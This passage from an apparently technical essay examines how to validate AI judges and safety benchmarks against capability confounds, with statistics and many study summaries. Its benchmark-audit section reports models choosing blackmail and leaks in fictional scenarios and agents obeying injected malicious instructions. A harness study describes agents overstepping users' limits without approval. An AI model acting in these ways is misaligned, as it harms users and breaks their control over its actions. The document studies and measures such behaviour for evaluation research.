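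The same thing could happen when a developer uses a judge to test whether a new training method makes models more honest. Suppose the method adds 0.2 to honesty directly but also raises capability by 0.5, and each unit of capability lowers honesty by 0.6. The overall effect is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the method makes models slightly less honest. A comparison that adjusts for capability would give an effect of +0.2.

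### Building the adjustment into the score

Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep adjusting for capability even when they should. Early work on whether image classifiers cope with blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later work moved away from them. Once a safety score becomes popular, researchers face pressure to raise it in the easiest way, which is often to make the model stronger. Ren and colleagues prefer scores that capability can't easily raise.

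Their example is calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, this works out to

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and gets 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is 95% sure and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925, which looks much better.

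Ren and colleagues found that chat models with better Brier scores also tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.955. When they kept only the calibration term of the Brier score, the correlation fell to 0.20. An honesty judge could similarly avoid rewarding a model for knowing more facts by comparing its statements with its own beliefs, as the MASK benchmark does.

Unlike partial correlation, this approach needs no capability index. But the developer has to know which part of the score reflects capability, and few target qualities are measured by a score that can be separated into parts as easily as the Brier score.

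### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies partial correlation to four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The statistical problem is the same for these benchmark scores as for a single judge's grades. R-Judge tests models as judges by having them read records of what agents did and decide which were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

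The panel had up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine organizations. AgentDojo covered only five of them, too few to analyze. Wang and colleagues averaged each model's standardized scores on MMLU and GPQA to get a capability index. They ran both tests themselves under one protocol instead of using developers' published scores.

They then compared the safety scores with three outside results: success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in 100 fictional decisions, and safe responses to 50 forbidden prompts under three published jailbreaks. They converted everything to ranks, predicted the ranks from capability, and correlated the residuals. The first row below shows how capability itself correlates with each result, and the other rows show partial correlations adjusted for capability. Each correlation is based on 19 to 21 models.

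| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index (unadjusted) | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Specificity is the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels harmless. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model flags.

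Capability predicted task success fairly well, and none of the safety scores detectably improved the prediction. But with 18 models, the study could have missed a real improvement. It had an 80% chance of detecting only partial correlations of about 0.62 or more, and would have missed one the size of judge B's 0.47 about half the time. Wang and colleagues resampled whole organizations to get an interval for AgentHarm and task success, which ran from −0.79 to +0.23.

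The only large partial correlation is +0.72, between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. The index barely correlates with resistance to jailbreaks, so it can't explain this result. A shared grader is a more serious worry, since OpenAI models graded both tests. But the partial correlation was still +0.67 when Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with the share of requests that a Gemini model counted as refused.

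The most likely explanation is that both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Their agreement is good convergent evidence that AgentHarm measures such compliance, but it doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety in general. The result also depends on which models could run the test. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90, the interval would have been −0.22 to +0.90.

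Capability also confounds AgentHarm scores, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A less capable model can therefore score higher on safety. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the panel, had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks.

The correlation with capability also depends on the metric. On R-Judge, models' MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with F1, the benchmark's headline metric, but at only 0.16 with specificity. F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right, and it gives no direct credit for recognizing harmless records, which is what specificity measures. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

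### Correlations that change with the panel

Wang and colleagues later added newer models and repeated two of the comparisons. In the original 21 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks was −0.44, meaning that stronger models were more likely to choose them. The correlation was +0.54 in the first six models they added, +0.01 in the next 13, and −0.16 across all 40.

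The data don't establish that newer models have broken the link between capability and this kind of misbehavior, since the 95% interval for the change in correlation runs from −0.25 to +0.78. There may have been no link to begin with, because the interval around the original correlation of −0.44 included zero. Capability's correlation with resistance to jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34 over the same expansion, but that change could also be due to chance.

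Among the first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to have low specificity on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. This earlier result had already disappeared by the time the sample reached 18 models, when the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

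The expanded panel also shows a weakness of adjusting all models with a single line. The rank correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was +0.71 among five Anthropic models and −1.00 among four Mistral models. These groups are tiny (four models fall in exactly reverse order by chance one time in 24), so the true correlations may differ less. But if they do differ, a single adjustment would overcorrect some developers' models and undercorrect others or shift them in the wrong direction.

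### Judges that favor similar models

Even a perfect adjustment for capability does not remove other common causes, such as how similar an evaluated model is to the judge.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) had 38 or 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions in their own words. Nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, which gave a measure of accuracy that didn't depend on any judge.

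Those multiple-choice answers also showed how similar each model was to each judge. Simple agreement would be misleading, because accurate models agree a lot just by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of the questions. So the researchers measured agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

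If those two models matched on 91% of the questions, their similarity would be 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they give each option.

The judges' scores correlated at 0.84 on average with the judged model's similarity to the judge. Much of this comes from capability, because weak models tend to resemble strong judges less. Partial correlations that adjust for multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B, and all nine were statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had higher multiple-choice accuracy (51% versus 41%).

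Goel and colleagues conclude that judges favor models like themselves. But multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of how good the models' free-form answers were. When the researchers had five judges grade those answers against the correct ones, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did particularly well compared with their multiple-choice results. A Qwen judge that gave Qwen models high marks may therefore have been partly right.

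The published regression for the Qwen2.5-7B judge implies that the judge's scores correlated at about 0.93 with multiple-choice accuracy and 0.92 with similarity, and that accuracy and similarity correlated at about 0.87. If multiple-choice accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the true quality of the free-form answers, quality alone could produce all three figures and this judge's partial correlation of 0.60. But the judge's scores would then have to correlate with true quality at about 0.99, which seems too high for a small model. I suspect that some favoritism is real but that the partial correlations overstate it.

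Studies of whether judges prefer their own answers face the same difficulty, since a strong model's answers may deserve high marks. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between its marks for its own work and for others' work, but nearly every other judge also rated its work among the best. The study found no significant self-preference once it accounted for quality and for differences between judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a more direct control, which takes questions the judge got wrong and compares how often the judge favors its own wrong answer with how often it favors a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

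## Comparing models of similar strength and answers to the same prompt

A developer can compare models of nearly equal capability instead of adjusting for capability statistically. The developer can then narrow the comparison to versions of one model, and finally to several answers to the same prompt.

Matching models on a capability index has the same weakness as adjusting for it. In the toy model, if the index correlates with true capability at 0.9, judge A still correlates with the votes at 0.45 among models with the same index value, the same as after adjustment. One advantage of matching is that it works even if the relation between capability and scores is curved.

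Choosing models with nearly equal votes does not give the developer a fair group to compare, because a weaker model has to be more honest to win the same votes. In the toy model, capability and honesty are independent overall, but they correlate at about −0.65 within such a group.

### How one very weak system raises a correlation

Translation researchers met this problem before AI judges existed. Every year, the Conference on Machine Translation tests automatic metrics, programs that score translations. It correlates each metric's average scores for the competing systems with human ratings of those systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalyzed the 2019 results by drawing random groups of ten from the 22 English–German systems, one of which was far worse than the rest. Whenever a group included that system, every metric in the test correlated with the human ratings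 at more than 0.97.

Some arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose a metric's scores are unrelated to the human ratings across nine systems, and the tenth system is d standard deviations below the average of the other nine on both. The correlation across all ten is

d² / (10 + d²)

This is 0.71 if d is 5 and 0.91 if d is 10, even though the metric can't rank any two of the other nine systems.

Mathur and colleagues then removed the outliers and recalculated the correlations:

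| Metric | English–Kazakh, all 11 systems | Without 2 outliers | English–German, all 22 systems | Without 2 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| ESIM | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, looks almost as good as the neural metric ESIM on the full English–German panel, but ESIM is clearly ahead once the outliers are removed. YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text instead of with a human translation, and its correlation of 0.92 depended entirely on the outliers.

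To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues calculated

z = (rating − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

and dropped systems with a z above 2.5 or below −2.5. They avoided the ordinary mean and standard deviation because an outlier distorts both. For example, if five systems have ratings of 65, 63, 62, 60 and 20, the last is only 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, but its z is about −14.

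The rule uses only the human ratings. A system with an ordinary human rating and a bizarre metric score isn't an outlier, because the mismatch is evidence about the metric. But removing outliers by human rating can still hide a metric's mistakes. In the Gujarati–English contest, most metrics scored one very weak system too high, so removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. A developer should therefore report the correlation with and without the outliers.

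### Close pairs and neighboring ranks

Even without outliers, a panel can contain many easy comparisons. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* addressed this by calculating Kendall's tau only over pairs of systems with similar metric scores. In one dataset of 16 summarization systems, the metric BERTScore had a tau of 0.77 with human ratings across all 120 pairs. Across the 20% of pairs with the closest scores, tau was 0.42, which corresponds to 17 pairs in the right order and 7 in the wrong order.

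Most of the apparent accuracy of ROUGE, a popular metric based on shared words, came from pairs that were far apart. The closest 20% of pairs were less than 0.5 ROUGE points apart, about the size of the improvement that summarization papers typically reported. ROUGE's tau for these pairs was 0.08, which means it ordered about 13 of every 24 correctly, compared with 12 by chance. In a second dataset, its tau for the closest pairs was 0.0.

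The same thing happens with language models. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) compared the rankings from more than 40 benchmarks. Two benchmarks agreed less on a set of models with neighboring ranks than on a random set of the same size, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller. Benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three models.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend sampling at least ten models at random from the whole range, because correlations vary widely between small panels, with a standard deviation that approached 0.25. They also recommend reporting agreement among sets of 5, 10 and 20 neighboring models. Correlations from a wide panel are steadier partly because capability dominates them, so the figures for neighboring models are more useful for validating an honesty judge than the figure for the whole range.

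### Nine similar models and five judges

Han and Kim's nine models were a fairly narrow panel, since all were competing on Chatbot Arena in mid-2025. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that the judges would agree poorly with individual votes (median kappa below 0.6) but still rank the models well (median tau above 0.8). The median kappa was 0.217, as expected, but the median tau was only 0.667.

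A tau of 0.667 across nine models means that 30 of the 36 pairs are in the right order. Han and Kim tested whether random errors could explain results like this. They simulated judges that declared ties and agreed with the voters as often as the real ones did, but with the disagreements placed at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the range these simulations usually produced.

Random errors can shrink the gap between two models without changing which one ranks higher. If voters prefer model X to model Y in 60% of comparisons, and a judge matches the vote 60% of the time with random errors, X still wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the judge's verdicts. X's lead shrinks from 20 points to 4, but enough comparisons will reveal it. Bias doesn't average out over more comparisons. With nine models, though, a noisy judge and a biased one can easily have the same tau.

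Han and Kim found the biases by examining individual comparisons instead of the ranking. They took comparisons in which exactly one of the two models came from a given company, and compared that company's win rate with the judge to its win rate with the voters. The Claude Opus 5.5 judge gave Anthropic's models a win rate about 10 points higher than the voters did, and Alibaba's models a win rate 19 points lower. Compared with the voters, GPT-6 Luna gave Anthropic's models a win rate 25 points higher, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave them one 10 points lower.

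More data didn't help the biased judges much. On 23 pairs of models, the voters preferred one model by at least 60% to 40%. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' favorite with just 25 verdicts on 22 of these pairs. Opus failed to do so on 8 pairs and Luna on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. (Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt it.)

This doesn't prove that the voters were right, since a judge that gives more weight to accuracy than presentation would also disagree with them systematically. But such differences in taste can decide the ranking in a panel of similar models, whereas differences in capability would mostly outweigh them in a panel of models that vary widely in strength.

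### Lost range or an invalid judge

A low correlation across models of similar strength may mean that the judge is invalid, or that the models are so alike that noise hides the real differences between them. Mathur and colleagues give an extreme example from the German–English contest. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 across the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 across the top four. The two groups share three systems, so we can conclude little about BLEU from a change this large.

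The small number of models adds noise. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes that with 15 models, a rank correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.27.

The other source is error in each model's average. Here developers can use the standard formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of judge averages × reliability of outcomes)

where reliability is again the share of the variance that reflects real differences, here between models. Suppose the true standard deviation of a judge's averages is 10 points in a wide panel and 2 points in a narrow one, and each average has a standard error of 1.5 points. The reliability is 100/102.25 = 0.98 in the wide panel but 4/6.25 = 0.64 in the narrow one. If the outcome is equally reliable, even a perfect judge would have an observed correlation of only about 0.64 in the narrow panel. An observed 0.5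 would then be quite good, since it implies a true correlation of about 0.78.

To estimate reliability, a developer can split the prompts into two random halves, average each model's scores in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full averages is 2h/(1 + h), so an h of 0.47 gives 0.64. The same method works for the votes.

The outcomes used to validate a judge are often measured less precisely than the judge's scores. In the summarization study, each metric's ranking of the systems hardly changed when the researchers resampled the thousands of test documents, but people had rated only 100 summaries per system. Two resampled human rankings agreed at a tau of only about 0.80 to 0.85, even with the easy comparisons included. The researchers recommend spending new human effort on direct comparisons between close systems.

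Benchmarks have the same limit. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) compared small subsets of a benchmark with the full version and found that they agreed less on which of two models was better when the models had similar scores. Both versions contain the same kind of question, so validity is not at issue in that test.

So a developer who gets a low correlation should first check the reliabilities:

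- If either is low, the panel can't settle the question, and the remedy is more prompts or more votes.
- If both are high and the correlation is still low with a narrow interval, lost range isn't the explanation. The models really differ in the judge's scores and in the outcome, but in different ways.

In the second case the judge is probably invalid, provided that the outcome responds to honesty at all, which votes might not. Scoring the same models with a trusted measure of honesty, such as expert grades, helps to check this. If the expert grades correlate with the outcome and the judge's scores don't, the judge has missed differences in honesty that the experts detected.

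Close rankings can also change with the judge. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on research work, two judges gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 93% of 9,874 checklist items (kappa 0.717). In 648 of the 715 disagreements, the Qwen-based judge passed an item that the DeepSeek-based judge failed, so leniency explains much of the difference. Even so, on a smaller set of tasks covering seven models, changing the judge reordered some of them, mostly those ranked next to each other. In a panel made up only of closely ranked models, every comparison would be of this kind.

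Some judges may also really be worse at detecting small differences in quality. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that translation metrics were least sensitive when the translations were good and varied little. If a developer wants to use a judge to choose among strong models, poor performance on small differences matters even if the judge does well elsewhere.

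### Versions of one model

Two models with the same index value can still differ in training data, style and strengths. Versions of one model, such as checkpoints from one training run or copies with different fine-tuning or instructions, share most of these. Habits that all the versions share can't affect the correlation.

Another way to vary one model is to build AI agents from it with different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of model and harness on helping simulated users without being asked. It measured how well each agent did the work and whether it went further without approval than the user wanted, and the two measures correlated at only 0.34. An AI judge also scored how much users would trust each agent, and its scores followed the quality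 of the work more closely than whether the agent respected the user's limits.

People's trust in an agent seems to depend on whether it stays within their limits, not just on its capability. In a study with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after an agent overstepped once, even when the result was correct. If one model ran in several harnesses that differed mainly in how often the agent asked for approval, a valid trust judge should rank the resulting agents by how well they kept to users' limits, while a judge that mostly tracks capability would barely separate them. But harnesses and fine-tuning can also change capability, so the developer still has to measure it for each version.

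Versions of one model may differ little in honesty as well as capability, and a developer may have only a few of them. To get more comparisons, the developer can pool several families by subtracting each family's average from its members' judge scores and outcomes, then correlating the remainders across all families. Five families of four versions give 15 independent differences within families, instead of the 3 from a single family. The same method works for groups of equally capable models, so a panel can cover a wide range of capability while comparing only models of similar capability.

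### Answers to the same prompt

Comparing individual answers introduces a second common cause, the difficulty of the prompt. Even if all the answers come from one model, a judge can get a good correlation across different prompts by recognizing which ones are hard.

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, demonstrated this with metrics that they had deliberately deprived of information. One saw only the source text, so it gave every translation of that text the same score. Another saw only the translation. They entered both in the 2023 Chinese–English metrics contest and ranked all the metrics by their correlation with human ratings, calculated in three ways:

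| Metric | All translations together | Within each translation system | Within each source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the source text | 4th | 3rd | 14th (last) |
| Sees only the translation | 3rd | 2nd | 11th |
| GEMBA-MQM, a judge built on GPT-4 | 7th | 9th | 1st |

A metric with no access to the translations beat a GPT-4 judge at rating them, apparently because it had learned which texts are hard to translate. Holding the translation system fixed didn't expose this problem, but comparing translations of the same text did, because difficulty is then constant. In that comparison, the GPT-4 judge, which wasn't trained to imitate human ratings, rose to first (metrics that didn't differ significantly share a rank).

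Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, applied the same idea to AI judges. The study used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each, a GPT-5 judge, and a stored reference score for every answer. Landesberg split each score into two parts:

score = average for the prompt + the answer's difference from that average

The correlation between judge and reference was 0.47 across all answers, but 0.27 across the differences within prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.30. Prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By Robinson's formula, with prompts in place of models, about 0.41 of the 0.47 came from agreement about prompts, and only 0.06 from agreement about which answer to a prompt was better.

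The gap between the two correlations is smaller when differences between prompts explain less of the variance. On 512 math prompts where each answer was either right or wrong, only 30% of the variance in correctness was between prompts, and the correlations were 0.38 and 0.30.

Outliers have the same effect here as in the translation contests. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each of the 5,000 prompts, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the original four answers apart.

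Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Every judge did worse within prompts, and the order changed slightly, with GPT-4.1-mini overtaking Claude Sonnet 4. The right column matters more for a developer who uses a judge to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. Landesberg accepts that correlations across many prompts can still be suitable for comparing whole models.

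A low correlation within prompts can also come from a coarse scoring scale. The GPT-5 judge used only about 20 different scores, so it tied two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. It could still detect many of the differences between tied answers. When Landesberg showed it both answers side by side, it preferred the better one in 78.5% of the pairs that it had tied but the reference had not.

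### General quality within a prompt

Comparing answers to the same prompt controls for the prompt's difficulty, but not for capability if the answers come from different models. In Landesberg's main test, one of the four answers came from a model with 405 billion parameters and the others from a model with 70 billion. Controlling for both requires several answers to the same prompt from one model.

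Landesberg tried this in a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers to each from Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.70 across all answers and 0.29 within prompts. With so few prompts, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.49. But this design is easy to enlarge, since generating new answers costs a developer far less than training new models.

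Even these answers differ in general quality. A model that responds four times may reason carefully in one answer and make a mistake in another, and the careful answer may also be clearer and more polished. The scores of an honesty judge that rewards polish would then match the outcome because of polish rather than honesty, as judge A's did across models.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) provides evidence that this happens with translations. In the 2024 English–German contest, a metric given only the source text correlated with human ratings at 0.26 across all translations and at exactly 0 among translations of the same text. For a metric given only the translation, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.30. That metric could not measure faithfulness to the source, but fluency alone gave it a higher correlation within texts than BLEU's 0.20.

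Part of the trouble is that researchers usually calculate a separate correlation for each text and average them, but each is based on fewer than 30 translations. If all the translations of a text are perfect except one with a trivial error, that error determines the text's correlation. Dilanni and Deutsch instead take the difference in scores between every two translations of the same text, pool these differences across texts, and calculate a single correlation, so large differences count for more. By this method, the translation-only metric scores 0.22 and falls from 11th to 16th of 26, still ahead of BLEU at 0.15.

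A developer can run a similar test on an honesty judge that checks answers against source documents. The judge scores several answers to each prompt twice, once with the documents and once without. If its scores correlate with the outcome within prompts about equally well both times, the judge is probably responding to how well the answers are written, since it can't check their claims without the documents.

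## Changing the judged quality while capability stays fixed

Even two answers to the same prompt from the same model can differ in several ways. A developer testing an honesty judge can avoid this by replacing one true statement in an answer with a false one and changing nothing else. General capability then can't explain why anyone rates the two versions differently.

The developer can then measure the judge's score and the outcome, such as how many users vote for the edited answer. A lower score shows that the judge detects the dishonesty, and a changed outcome shows that honesty affects the outcome. Either can happen without the other. Suppose the false statement is an invented source that users never look up. A good honesty judge would give the edited answer a lower score, but the votes would stay the same, so they would be a poor check on the judge.

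The toy model shows what each kind of change would do:

| Change | Votes | Judge A | Judge B | Perfect measure of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty rises by 1, capability fixed | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +1 |
| Capability rises by 1, honesty fixed | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |

The top row immediately distinguishes judges A and B, which are hard to tell apart from their correlations with the votes. Editing answers also doesn't require a large panel of models, because each edited answer is a new data point.

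The bottom row shows that Judge B responds to honesty, but a change in capability moves its score three times as much. A judge that passes a test with planted lies can therefore still rank models mostly by capability. To check for this, a developer would also have to edit things like polish and measure how far the score moves.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

In forecasting, researchers found a correlation across models and then changed the judged quality directly. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wanted to evaluate a model's forecasts before the outcomes were known. They couldn't measure accuracy yet, but they could measure whether the forecasts contradicted each other.

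A consistency check takes questions with a known logical relation and tests whether the model's probabilities respect it. In the negation check, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. A model fails if it gives 0.5 to Donald Trump being elected president and 0.7 to someone else being elected. One measure of how badly it fails is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against both forecasts:

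violation = −2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

Here p is the probability of the event and q is the probability of its opposite. The violation is 0 when p and q add up to 1. It is about 0.043 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7, and about 0.01 for 0.5 and 0.6, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing.

The conditional check, one of ten used, tests whether the probability of one event, multiplied by the probability of a second event given the first, equals the probability of both. For example, a model that gives a candidate a 0.5 chance of being nominated, and a 0.6 chance of winning the election if nominated, should give a 0.3 chance of both happening.

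Here a formula scores consistency instead of a language model, but it is validated the same way as an AI judge. Consistency is the target quality, and accuracy is the outcome. Paleka and colleagues tested up to 15 forecasters, built from eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Across these forecasters, they correlated the average violation with forecast error, measured by the Brier score, for questions from forecasting websites and for questions written from news articles. The table gives two figures for each consistency measure, the first based on the trader's profit and the second on a statistical test.

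| Correlated with the Brier score | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 and 0.87 | 0.71 and 0.69 |
| Negation check | 0.60 and 0.67 | −0.36 and −0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 and 0.85 | 0.49 and 0.66 |
| Error rate on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations, one for each combination of ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures, and five were negative. The combined figures, from 0.49 to 0.85, are a fairer summary.

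Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. They also compare against MMLU, the exam-style test, as a baseline that needs no judge. The combined consistency score beats it by 0.07 to 0.30, which is some evidence that consistency carries information beyond capability.

This isn't strong evidence, though. If the 15 forecasters were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.60 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.85 and 0.05 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.55. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the forecasters share a model. MMLU is also a rather weak baseline here, because a strong model whose training data ends early knows less about recent events and can forecast worse than its MMLU score would suggest.

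### Forcing the forecasts to agree

Paleka and colleagues then made one model's forecasts more consistent without changing the model. For each question, their program had GPT-4o-mini forecast the answer to that question and to a logically related one, such as its negation. It then replaced the original forecast with one that reconciled the two. For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.7 to its opposite, the 0.7 implies 0.3 for the event. The program averages 0.5 and 0.3 on the log-odds scale, which gives about 0.40. It can repeat this in further rounds, each starting from the previous round's corrected forecasts.

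They tried the correction with the negation check and two others. In the paraphrase check, a reworded question must get the same probability. In the expected-evidence check, the model forecasts an event twice, once assuming that a related event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by how likely the related event is, must equal the model's ordinary forecast.

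The results below are for news questions after four rounds of correction. Lower is better in every column.

| Corrected for | Violation of that check, before and after | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
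| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction greatly reduced violations of the check it targeted but did not reliably improve accuracy. Correcting for negation nearly eliminated negation contradictions but made the forecasts less accurate.

This refutes the claim that any method of making a model's forecasts more consistent also makes them more accurate. A model that answers 50% to every question is an extreme case that also refutes it, because the model passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks perfectly but its forecasts are useless.

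The experiment doesn't rule out the weaker claim that consistency is a sign of skill in models whose forecasts nobody has corrected. If a model represents a situation accurately, its forecasts may be consistent because they all come from that same representation. Correcting the forecasts changes the numbers but not the representation, so it can break the link between consistency and skill.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about overall consistency than it seems. The negation correction raised violations of the conditional check from 0.062 to 0.131 and the average violation across all ten checks by half, so its forecasts became less consistent overall as well as less accurate. Across the table's five rows, a lower average violation mostly goes with a lower Brier score. But five versions of one model can't establish a trend, and there is another explanation for the two rows that improved.

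### Why some corrections help

The paraphrase correction averages a model's forecasts for several wordings of one question. Averaging reduces random error, so it should improve accuracy even if consistency itself has no effect on accuracy. Random error would then be a common cause of inconsistency and inaccuracy.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues provide evidence for this in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). They had GPT-5.1 search the news and forecast 1,587 events, along with several logically related versions of each. Then they compared ways of making the forecasts more consistent. In the table, a violation means that the probabilities don't add up to 1 when exactly one of the events must happen.

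| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have GPT-5.1 reconcile the numbers | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten separate runs for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to revise forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% |
| Same, with no penalty for inconsistency in training | −9.7% | −52% |
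| Same, with the reasoning removed | −2.7% | −82% |

The top two methods both made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one slightly improved their accuracy and the other reduced it. Averaging ten runs treats each question separately, so it doesn't force related forecasts to agree. It still removed a good part of the inconsistency, and it improved accuracy more than either of the top two methods.

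The most accurate methods used a smaller language model that read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts before revising them. Removing the penalty for inconsistency did not detectably change the model's accuracy, but removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. The improvement therefore seems to come from better use of the evidence. Consistency improved along with accuracy, even when training did not directly reward it.

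An example from Yuan and colleagues shows how enforcing consistency can make a correct forecast wrong. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one number must be wrong, because every win by 5% is also a win by 1%, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone. The nearest consistent answer is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, this correction moves the first forecast away from the correct value.

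This may be what went wrong with the negation correction. GPT-5.1 forecast negated questions less accurately than the originals, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152. If GPT-4o-mini had the same weakness, the correction mixed decent forecasts with worse ones.

### Training a trait into a model

A developer can train a trait into a model and compare that model with the unmodified version, instead of adjusting its outputs afterwards as these corrections do.

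Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, did this with forecasting skill. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions they wrote from news articles. The training rewarded correct answers and confidence that matched the result, but not consistency.

The trained model forecast more accurately than the original. It also did better on most of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, which covered events up to 2028, though it did worse on negation. So raising accuracy tended to raise consistency, while forcing consistency did not reliably raise accuracy. One would expect this if skill produces both. Consistency could still be a useful clue about accuracy when choosing between ordinary models, but it looks like a poor target when trying to improve one.

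The same design would suit an honesty judge. A developer would train one copy of a model to be more honest and another copy on the same amount of unrelated material, then have the judge score both. The second copy controls for the changes in style that any extra training can cause. The examples of honesty shouldn't come from the judge under test, or the model may learn only what that judge scores highly.

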